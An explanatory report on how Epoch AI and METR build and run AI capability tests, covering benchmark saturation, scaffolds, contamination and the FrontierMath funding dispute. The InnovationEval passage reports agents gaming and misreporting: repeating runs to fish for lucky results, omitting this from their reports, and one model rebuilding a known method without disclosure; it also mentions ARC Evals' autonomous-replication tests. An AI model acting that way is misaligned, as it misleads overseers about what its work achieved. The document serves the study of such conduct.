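# AI forecasting groups that build and run their own capability tests

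## Why groups that tracked AI trends began to build tests

AI forecasters try to estimate how capable artificial intelligence systems will become, and by when. They work from data such as the computing power used to train a model and the model's results on tests. For years they got the test results from others, usually the academics who wrote the tests or the companies that built the models. Two nonprofit research organizations, Epoch AI and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter"), now write their own tests, run them on new models, publish the scores and fit trends to them. A measuring group is an organization that tracks AI trends, builds or runs the tests behind them, and draws or publishes forecasts from the results.

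For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Epoch built the index, computed the score and fitted the trend.

### How a test produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tester gives each task to the model, marks the answer by the rule, and reports the share of tasks the model got right. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology at roughly doctoral level. Marking takes no judgment because the tester only checks the model's choice against an answer key. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%, and only scores above that carry much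 information.

Tests of AI agents, meaning models that act on a computer over many steps, need a more elaborate setup. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, published a description of the one it used. A program prompts the model for its next action, carries out that action, such as running code or operating a browser, then sends back the result and prompts the model again. A typical task was to install the best available open-source language model on a server. Where a step could do harm in the real world, the testers simulated the outcome. If the model sent an email, a researcher received it and wrote the reply.

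A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so two careful testers can report different scores for the same model. ARC Evals, for example, made small changes to the prompts when a model got stuck, to see whether it could then succeed.

A human baseline is the time or score that skilled people achieve on the same task. David Rein, a METR researcher who also worked on GPQA, gave the example of writing a short script to process a small data file in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. An experienced data scientist would take perhaps a few minutes, while someone more junior might need 15 to 30. The baseline therefore depends a good deal on whom the tester hires.

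Test scores can also be inflated by contamination. Developers train models on text from the web, so if a test's questions and answers are on a public page, they may end up in the training data. The model can then reproduce an answer without solving anything. Testers usually guard against this by keeping some problems away from developers and using this held-out set to check a score independently. The defense weakens once a developer has a copy. OpenAI commissioned a mathematics test, FrontierMath, from Epoch AI. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that OpenAI's sole access among AI companies had diminished confidence in the results for OpenAI's models.

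Unsolved problems offer stronger protection because no answer can leak until somebody solves them. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced an Epoch benchmark of 68 mathematical problems, all still unsolved in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget.

### Why a percentage is hard to forecast

Benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen below 100%. Rein also spoke of a "noise ceiling", the level at which a benchmark's own errors stop scores from rising. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a flawless model will score about 95%.

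The cap makes scores hard to extrapolate well before anyone reaches it. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 40% to 80% in a year. Extending a straight line gives 120% for the next year, which is impossible. One solution is to extrapolate the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 40% the odds are 2 to 3, and at 80% they are 4 to 1, a sixfold rise. Another sixfold rise gives 24 to 1, or 96%, and one more gives 144 to 1, or 99.3%. These forecasts stay below 100%, but equal steps of assumed improvement raise the score by 40 points, then 16, then about 3, and a few faulty questions would hide that last gain.

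Benchmarks are also short-lived. Rein pointed out that the tasks in a benchmark tend to come from one domain or have similar difficulty, so models fail nearly all of them for a while, then improve quickly until they get nearly all of them right. The benchmark is useful for measuring progress only during the period of improvement, and a typical one lasts one to three years. GPQA appeared in November 2023, and by late September 2025 Rein thought it was mostly saturated, or close to it. Ten months earlier, Epoch AI (2024) had chosen GPQA's Diamond subset as one of the first two tests for a public results hub meant to track the hardest and most informative benchmarks.

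When a test saturates, someone writes a harder one, and scores on the new test do not continue the old trend. Nobody in 2023 could have forecast a 2026 model's score on a test that did not yet exist. Rein told AXRP that before METR's work on the problem, people compared benchmarks by eye. They could see that models solved simple problems in 2017 and far harder ones in 2025, but they had no single number for how much the models had improved.

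A forecastable quantity needs a continuous scale wide enough to cover both the weak models of the past and the strong ones still to come. Somebody has to measure it repeatedly by the same method. It also needs a fixed rule for interpreting the results, so that two people who bet on opposite outcomes can agree on who won.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, meets these conditions fairly well. It has no maximum, it spans many orders of magnitude, and each new model adds a data point, though outsiders often have to estimate the figure because developers do not always disclose it. A forecaster can plot the logarithm of compute against time, fit a straight line and read off the doubling time. But compute is an input, and knowing how much a developer used is not enough to tell what the resulting model can do.

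### Epoch AI: from data to tests

Epoch began as a group of volunteers who started collecting data on machine learning models in 2021. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, they thought the industry needed more rigor "in place of the hype and vibes". Their 2022 paper on training compute covered more than 100 models, and its success led them to found Epoch as an organization. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates the founding to April 2022.

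*Announcing Epoch* introduced Epoch AI's seven founders: Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Their stated mission was to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Their plan was to gather data on trends in machine learning and build quantitative forecasting models, and it did not include building tests. The trends would supply parameters for the models, and the models would show which trends deserved attention.

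Two and a half years later, on 27 November 2024, Epoch opened its public hub of test results, saying that the AI community often relied on developers' claims about their own models. Sevilla argued more broadly in 2025 that, by default, a few people close to the technology hold most of the information about AI, and everyone else gets only part of it, late. Epoch would build a benchmark, he wrote, if it would improve public understanding of where AI was heading. He was more hesitant about testing models before their release, because secrecy agreements with developers might prevent Epoch from sharing what it learned.

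Forecasting was once Epoch's whole purpose. It is now one of several activities in a wider mission to improve society's understanding of the drivers, progress and impact of AI, from a position "neutral to any specific agenda".

Most of the money donated to Epoch AI comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving's donations range from $1.96 million in June 2022 to $22.7 million in October 2026 and total about $47.8 million. The other donations with a stated amount total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 96% of the combined amount.

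Epoch also does paid work for clients including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and, for a small pilot, Anthropic, all of which make models that Epoch tests. When it considers a partnership, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything publishable. It takes no position on AI policy or on whether AI progress is good. Its diversified portfolio includes semiconductor and AI stocks, and Epoch argues that any gains from them would come when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it also gives Epoch a financial stake in the industry it measures.

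### METR: from dangerous abilities to a trend

METR began by building tests, not by tracking trends. It started as ARC Evals, a project Elizabeth (Beth) Barnes ran at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano. The project aimed to assess whether the most advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks to civilization. The team worked with Anthropic and OpenAI and focused on what it called autonomous replication, a model's ability to keep itself running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

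At the time the answer was no. Even the most capable public models seemed unable to manage fairly basic steps, though ARC Evals warned that its tests were not yet robust. Such a finding is much less useful to a forecaster than to a company deciding whether to release a model. A string of failures doesn't show how fast models are improving, or whether the next one will fail narrowly or by a wide margin.

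The project took the name METR in late 2023, and in March 2025 it published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Rein described the aim as finding a y-axis, one measure that could follow progress for longer than any single benchmark lasts. METR chose a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The tasks ran from a few seconds to eight or ten hours, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Why donate?* calls this research "now central to forecasts" of when AI will have transformative impacts. Although this is an appeal to donors, it fairly describes the new position of METR, which had set out to detect danger and was now supplying a number for other people to extrapolate.

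Concern about danger still motivates METR's work. METR describes itself as studying whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and its mission is to publish evidence about capabilities, risks and safeguards "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". Rein said that METR concentrates on software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research partly because its main threat scenarios depend on them. These skills are also easier to score automatically. Barnes has written that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything, and that its top priority is to develop the science.

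METR received its first large grant in October 2024. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), a funding collective housed at the nonprofit TED raised about $38 million for METR's joint project with the research institution RAND, of which METR received about $17 million. Later supporters include The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

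Unlike Epoch, METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes admitted that the group was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She cited the free access, as well as donations from individual employees of AI companies. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

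### Shared people and shared projects

Some forecasters have since moved into evaluation. Ajeya Cotra, the clearest case, wrote the biological anchors model, which forecasts transformative AI starting from comparisons with the computation in biological systems such as the brain. One of Epoch's first publications was a guide to the model. She then held several posts at Coefficient Giving and, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*, led its technical AI safety program in 2024. She now works at METR on threat modeling and risk assessment. Hobbhahn, who built models of AI timelines at Epoch, left to found Apollo Research, an AI safety organization whose work includes evaluations.

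Cotra has also forecast METR's own measure, the time horizon. In January 2026 the longest time horizon on METR's tasks was about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February METR estimated the time horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. She also doubted that her colleagues could build tasks hard enough to measure it. The scale has no upper limit, but the test was nearly saturated, and the 95% confidence interval for the February estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

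The two organizations have also developed closer ties. METR hired Epoch in 2025 to help build a software engineering benchmark. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a joint benchmark in which agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Schmidt Sciences supports both groups, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has given to Epoch and recommended grants to METR. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Epoch's main funder, advised METR without pay for a time, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*. These ties make agreement between Epoch and METR weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups, though they don't show that anyone has distorted a result.

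A group that wants to track a trend has good reason to test old and new models by the same method, and to notice early when its tasks are running out. Whether this makes its data better depends on how each test works. Combining forecasting with testing also poses a risk to neutrality. The same organization chooses the tasks, publishes the scores and has its reputation tied to the trend line through them, while it relies on the companies it measures for access and sometimes for fees.

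## Epoch AI's public hub of test results

Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub is a public website and database of AI models' scores on many benchmarks. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and collects scores on the others from outside sources. For several well-known models, readers can compare the developer's published score with one from a group that didn't build the model.

### What Epoch runs and what it imports

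The hub opened in November 2024 with two tests, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, the second of which contains the hardest questions from a collection of high-school competition mathematics. Epoch AI chose them because they were convenient to run, already widely used by researchers, and not yet saturated. As MATH Level 5 neared saturation, Epoch added a harder set of competition problems, Mock AIME 2024–2025. It also added FrontierMath, the mathematics test that OpenAI commissioned, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix realistic faults in software projects.

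Epoch keeps its settings as uniform as it can. On the three simpler tests (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and Mock AIME), it asks the model to reason step by step, without showing any worked examples. It gives no standing instructions before the question and leaves the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, at the default.

A model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and Mock AIME and eight times on MATH Level 5. It publishes the average score with an error bar of one standard error on each side. Repetition averages out this variation, but it doesn't make up for a small set of questions. GPQA Diamond has only 198, so a model that could answer 85% of all such questions might easily score two points higher or lower on these particular ones, however many times it took the test.

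Epoch gives a model no credit if it knows the answer but doesn't write it in the required format. This is how Yi-34B-Chat, an early open model, averaged 15% on a test where guessing would average 25%. The score is correct under Epoch's rules, but it is a poor measure of how much chemistry the model knew.

Epoch also includes scores from tests it does not run. It looks for tests that measure economically valuable work, are carefully scored and are widely used, especially if they would cost too much for Epoch to run itself. It takes the scores from official leaderboards or other primary sources, and names and links to the source of each one. Epoch keeps these scores in a separate table from its own, so readers who distrust them can easily leave them out.

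In February 2025 Epoch rebuilt the system behind the hub. According to Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), Epoch began storing the prompt, the model's response and the mark for every question. It also linked each score to Epoch's own records of the model's release date, developer and, in some cases, estimated training compute. Anyone can use these links to track how scores rise with compute, or how far open models lag behind closed ones.

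Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) offers its data as a spreadsheet file or through a programming library. The data are free to reuse with credit, though imported scores keep their original licenses. The question-by-question logs are harder to share because they contain the test questions. To keep those questions out of training data, Epoch makes visitors prove they are human before they can read a log. It withholds the MATH Level 5 logs while it discusses copyright, and for FrontierMath it shows only the model's work on ten public problems.

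### Developers' claims against Epoch's runs

In one early comparison, Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% across 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to different test settings but could not identify which ones, because people who publish scores often leave out the prompt and temperature they used.

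A ten-point gap is large and turned out to be unusual. Epoch AI later compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with the published ones for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
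| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It found no evidence, for instance, that developers were asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer, which tends to raise the score.

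The conclusion is reasonable for large overstatements, but the test is not sensitive enough to rule out small ones, because Epoch counted a gap as significant only if it reached roughly 4 to 6 points, depending on the model. The Mistral figure came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. In six of the other seven comparisons, the developer published a slightly higher score than Epoch's, and the average gap is 1.1 points. That could be chance, or developers may know which settings suit their own models.

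The sample also leaves out the one known exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Epoch took a single model from each company and Anthropic's was Opus 4.1. GPQA Diamond is also a simple test to run, and developers and outsiders have far more room to disagree when a model has to use tools.

### Why two testers get different scores

Epoch AI studied this problem in its newsletter, starting with the wording of the question. Four popular testing programs present GPQA Diamond differently, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has too few questions for that range to be statistically significant, and Epoch saw about as much variation when it kept the setup the same. Prompts once mattered more, but small changes to them have little effect on modern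 reasoning models in a test this simple.

Scaffolds matter much more. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* puts the two models' scores between about 55% and 72%, based on Epoch's charts.

Testers can run every model in the same scaffold, the software around the model, which makes the comparison fair but may hide what the best models can do. Using each developer's best product instead gives a result closer to the limit of current ability, but it makes the model's quality hard to separate from the software's. Testers who adjust the scaffold for each model may also tune it to the test. For measuring a trend, the standard scaffold is usually safer, as long as readers remember that it gives a conservative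 figure.

Faults in the test environment can distort results even more. The Decoder reports that a coding model, IQuest-Coder, beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench because someone had left the full project history, including later corrections, in the test environment, and the model read the solutions there.

A model's score can also depend on which company runs it. Developers of open models publish the files, and many hosting companies offer access to the same model over the internet. Epoch ran GPQA Diamond on several open models through different hosts, keeping everything else constant. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through the best hosts and below 40% through the worst, according to The Decoder's reading of the chart. Some hosts refused requests when busy, some returned empty or unfinished answers, and some cut answers off at a shorter length than they advertised.

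In this experiment, Epoch retried each failed request up to three times before counting it as a wrong answer. It normally clears such errors before publishing a score on the hub, so the experiment overstates the risk to the hub's own scores. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, paid for the credits used on its platform. Epoch kept editorial control and reported several faults in models it reached through OpenRouter, which is some evidence that the sponsorship did not soften the findings.

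Scores can depend even on which of the developer's interfaces testers use. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface, but the hub's documentation lists the older one for OpenAI's models.

These findings also complicate the comparison with developers' claims. Epoch writes that testers of open models often have to experiment with outside hosts until they can reproduce a known score. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty host, but the known score is usually the developer's, so a tester who keeps adjusting the setup until the scores match has not independently confirmed the developer's claim.

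### How a change of method bends a trend

Suppose the best score on a coding test rises by 5 points every six months. A tester records 40%, 45% and 50% with one scaffold, then switches to another that adds 11 points, the largest difference Epoch found for GPT-5. The next three models score 66%, 71% and 76%, instead of the 55%, 60% and 65% they would have scored with the first scaffold.

A straight line fitted to all six results rises by 15.7 points a year, although the models improved by only 10. If a forecaster extends that line, it reaches 90% about nine and a half months after the last test. Using one scaffold throughout would have given a later date, two and a half years after the last test with the old scaffold or about 17 months with the new one. The 16-point jump in the middle of the mixed record also looks like a breakthrough.

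The tester should correct for this by running the old models again with the new scaffold. Subtracting 11 points from the later scores wouldn't work, because Epoch found that scaffolds have a larger effect on weaker models. A group needs its own testing system to rerun old models, and the models must still be available. Being able to do this is probably the strongest reason for a group that tracks trends to run tests itself.

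Hosting faults, by contrast, lower scores. Epoch found that hosts serve new models worse than established ones, and testers most want to measure new models quickly. A hurried tester could therefore score the latest open models too low and wrongly report that progress had slowed.

### Testing whether AI can do AI research

Tests become much more expensive to run as the tasks get longer. A single 19-day run of one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, the benchmark Epoch developed with METR, cost $2,600, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Sixteen runs at that price would cost $41,600 for one task and one model. The repetition that makes the GPQA Diamond scores so steady is therefore hard to afford on the most ambitious tests.

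One of these tests, InnovationEval, which Epoch introduced in October 2026, measures whether an AI agent can discover a new machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers found. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first version, which they based on a paper about Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method by which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They chose two models that had not seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

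Neither came close to matching SDPO's gain. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods Sol had access to, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar elapsed times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's method, the figure fell to 15%.

Both agents wrote reports that implied success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random differences between them. Even a useless method will produce a good-looking run if it is repeated enough times. Fable 5 described its own repeats as being "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its report mentioned them only in passing, while Sol's report left them out. Owen and Bye found this out because they could check the agents' transcripts, but someone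 who had only the reports might have recorded two successes.

Before Epoch finished the write-up, developers released newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without disclosing it, but still fell short of the original result. These models therefore seem to have trouble both coming up with ideas and implementing them. Astra's score cannot go on the same trend line as Sol's, however, because Astra had probably learned much of the answer in training.

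Epoch plans to expand and repeat the exercise, presumably with a new paper each time. Scores may then be hard to compare, because 15% of the gain from one paper may be much harder to achieve than 15% of the gain from another. For now, InnovationEval is a careful study of one problem, which is too little data to fit a trend line.

A separate experiment gives the negative result some support. A team led from Princeton reports in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that it gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars in computing and model access. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

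Figures from inside the industry look more encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These results are compatible with Epoch's, because an agent can become good at tasks that take a few hours and still be unable to run a whole project. OpenAI also measured its own models on its own work, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

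### What Epoch and its readers take on trust

Epoch can check a developer's score by rerunning the test, but this doesn't correct for contamination in the training data, which Epoch can't inspect. It warns that many models may have trained on material that overlaps with MATH Level 5.

Epoch has less evidence that imported scores are accurate, because it did not observe the runs and relies on each leaderboard's maintainers to verify what developers submit. The source links are useful for tracing where a score came from, but they don't establish that it is correct.

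Benchmarks themselves can also be faulty, including Epoch's own. In the July 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch announced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. In the October issue, Elliot Stewart reported that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break the benchmark. He also announced Benchmark Reviews, Epoch's effort to audit the quality of benchmarks and publish the findings.

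This makes Epoch a judge of tests in a field where it also sells and publishes them. The published logs are the best protection against any resulting bias, since a skeptic can read a model's GPQA Diamond answers and regrade them. On FrontierMath, the skeptic can do this for only ten problems and must rely on Epoch's grading for the rest.

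## FrontierMath, a mathematics test paid for by a developer it measures

FrontierMath is Epoch's benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for the test and holds most of the answers. Nearly all the problems are unpublished, which guards against contamination but means outsiders have to trust whoever holds the answers.

### How Epoch built the test

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. They signed confidentiality agreements for their work, and expert mathematicians vetted the problems. Job advertisements from the time offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality.

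Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a test in which every problem has one definite answer, often a whole number. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, which a program marks right or wrong. Before submitting, the model may reason and run its own code, using up to one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. This format avoids arguments about grading but leaves out proofs, which are most of what research mathematicians produce.

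In one of the published samples, the solver must find a polynomial p(x) of degree 19 for which the curve p(x) = p(y) splits into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. Only one such polynomial also meets the remaining conditions, which are that it has real coefficients and only odd powers of x, begins with x¹⁹ and ends with −19x. The solver then computes p(19), a number with 25 digits. The correct polynomial is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, which is closely related to the cosine function, and its curve consists of one line and nine ellipses.

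No model will hit a 25-digit number by luck, but one with broad mathematical knowledge might guess that a Chebyshev polynomial fits, compute the number, and get full marks without proving anything. Models do find such shortcuts. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

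Epoch sorts the problems into four tiers by difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Tier 4, which Epoch added in the summer of 2025, is research-level mathematics, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* estimates that a single problem can take an expert weeks. The original collection had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch published ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4 as samples, and it computes scores on the remaining 290 and 48.

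### The funding affair

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several potential funders for the full test and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, is the fullest account of their agreement.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 with a paper that did not name OpenAI. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch had asked for permission before the announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its new reasoning model, o3, on 20 December. OpenAI claimed there that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch revised the paper to thank OpenAI for its "support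 in creating the benchmark", but the acknowledgment did not reveal that OpenAI had access to the problems.

That came out in January, after a critic posted the facts on an internet forum. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quoted Carina Hong, a mathematics doctoral student at Stanford. She had spoken to six mathematicians who contributed significantly to the test, and none had known that OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, wrote that OpenAI secretly paid for the test and got privileged access in return.

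Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the freedom to be open, especially with the mathematicians. But by Epoch's own account, its contract with OpenAI already allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch told some of them and left many uninformed. The contract explains why the public didn't learn the sponsor's name, but not why mathematicians could write problems for the test without being told it had a corporate sponsor.

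### What OpenAI owned and what it could see

OpenAI owned all 300 problems it had commissioned. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the results, but it could not show the questions or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, apart from a planned held-out set of 50. OpenAI would also own those 50 and receive the questions, but Epoch would keep the solutions.

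Epoch was still developing the held-out set in January 2025. Besiroglu first wrote about it as though it were already in use, and Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, corrected the claim. Glazer believed OpenAI's 25% score was accurate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the rest. A written agreement would have been easier to enforce but not much easier to check, because outsiders can't inspect the training data. A company can also benefit from a hard test without training on it, for instance by using the scores to choose between experimental versions of a model.

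An OpenAI researcher denied that either had happened, in a statement that a forum user called bruce collected with others from the dispute. He wrote that OpenAI had downloaded FrontierMath long after freezing o3's training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. If his account is right, neither worry applies to o3, but only OpenAI was in a position to know whether it is.

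Epoch later gave exact figures for the private problems in the original collection:

| Part of the test | Private problems | Questions OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions Epoch holds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

Tier 4 is better protected because OpenAI does not have the held-out questions. In Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI has every question and could afford to hire mathematicians to work out the 53 missing answers, though there is no sign that it has done so.

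### Two scores for o3

On 18 April 2025, just after OpenAI had released o3 to the public, Epoch published its own result. The model scored about 10%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or given the model more computing time per problem. OpenAI also ran o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used the 290.

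The different problem sets can't account for the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If all 45 of those problems were among Epoch's 290 and o3 had failed all the others, it would still have scored almost 16% on Epoch's set. The rest of the gap must come from the scaffold, the computing time, chance or the model itself.

The model OpenAI released was different from the one behind its headline score. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that OpenAI said it had "tuned for speed" the released version. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said at the December launch that o3 passed 25% only with "aggressive" computing-time settings, and the company's December figures included a lower score that matched Epoch's. OpenAI therefore probably did not invent the headline number. It seems to have been a true result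 for an expensive configuration that customers never got, which is still misleading in an advertisement.

Less innocently, OpenAI could have adjusted the scaffold until the score looked good, since it could grade its own answers to most of the problems, or it could have trained on the problems despite its promise not to. The held-out problems offer a way to check for this, because a model that has seen the other answers should do worse on the problems whose answers Epoch kept back.

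Epoch has published such comparisons for later models. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4, the figures were 25% and 55%. Epoch says neither difference is statistically significant. Tiers 1 to 3 have only 53 held-out problems, so a gap there would have to reach roughly 15 points to be distinguishable from chance, and the comparison could easily miss a moderate advantage. The Tier 4 result is more reassuring, as is GPT-5 Pro's. That model solved eight Tier 4 problems across two runs, including five that OpenAI had no access to.

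These results concern models released months after o3, so they can't show that the December claim was accurate. The April run does show that Epoch was willing to publish a result that was embarrassing for its sponsor.

### The terms Epoch adopted afterwards

In January 2025 Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish that information without being asked. The first test of the promise was Tier 4, a set of harder problems that OpenAI had already commissioned. The public pages for Tier 4 state that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and Epoch's reports of new records include the number of problems OpenAI can see.

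Epoch also had a looser arrangement with xAI, which paid it to test Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025 and provided computing credits. Epoch signed no secrecy agreement and was free to publish whatever it found. Grok 4 scored 2%, partly because connection failures affected eight of the 48 problems and Epoch generally counted those as wrong.

OpenAI kept its exclusive access, so its researchers could still run experimental models on most of FrontierMath whenever they liked, while Anthropic and Google could not. Disclosure lets readers account for that advantage but doesn't remove it.

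### Errors in 42% of the problems

In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The grading program for one had marked correct answers wrong, so Epoch gave credit to five versions of OpenAI models that had solved it. The other had a mistake in the question. Epoch also corrected a public sample problem whose wording didn't match what its author meant to ask. Several models had correctly answered the question as written.

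In May Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Mathematicians then went through the collection, and Epoch released a second version on 12 June. In Tiers 1 to 3 it had corrected 123 problems and removed five, and in Tier 4 it had corrected 12 and removed seven. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, were corrected or removed. The new version has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4.

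Many errors survived for a year and a half on the test, even though experts had vetted it. One likely reason is that errors in an answer key are hard to notice when models are weak. When the best model solves 2% of the problems, nobody is surprised that it fails a particular one. Errors become easier to spot when strong models keep arriving at the same "wrong" answer. Keeping the problems secret to prevent contamination probably made matters worse, since few people could look at a problem and report a mistake.

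The errors also affected judgments about how high models could score. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Epoch published a newsletter article in October 2025 titled "Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models". Some of the rest was presumably out of reach for any solver because the answer key was wrong. Forecasters who assumed that a perfect score on the original test was possible were also mistaken.

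### From three problems to all but one

AI models went from solving almost none of the Tier 4 problems to solving nearly all of them in 14 months. The table's counts of solved problems are calculated from the published percentages and the number of private problems.

| When | Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | Original | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
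| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

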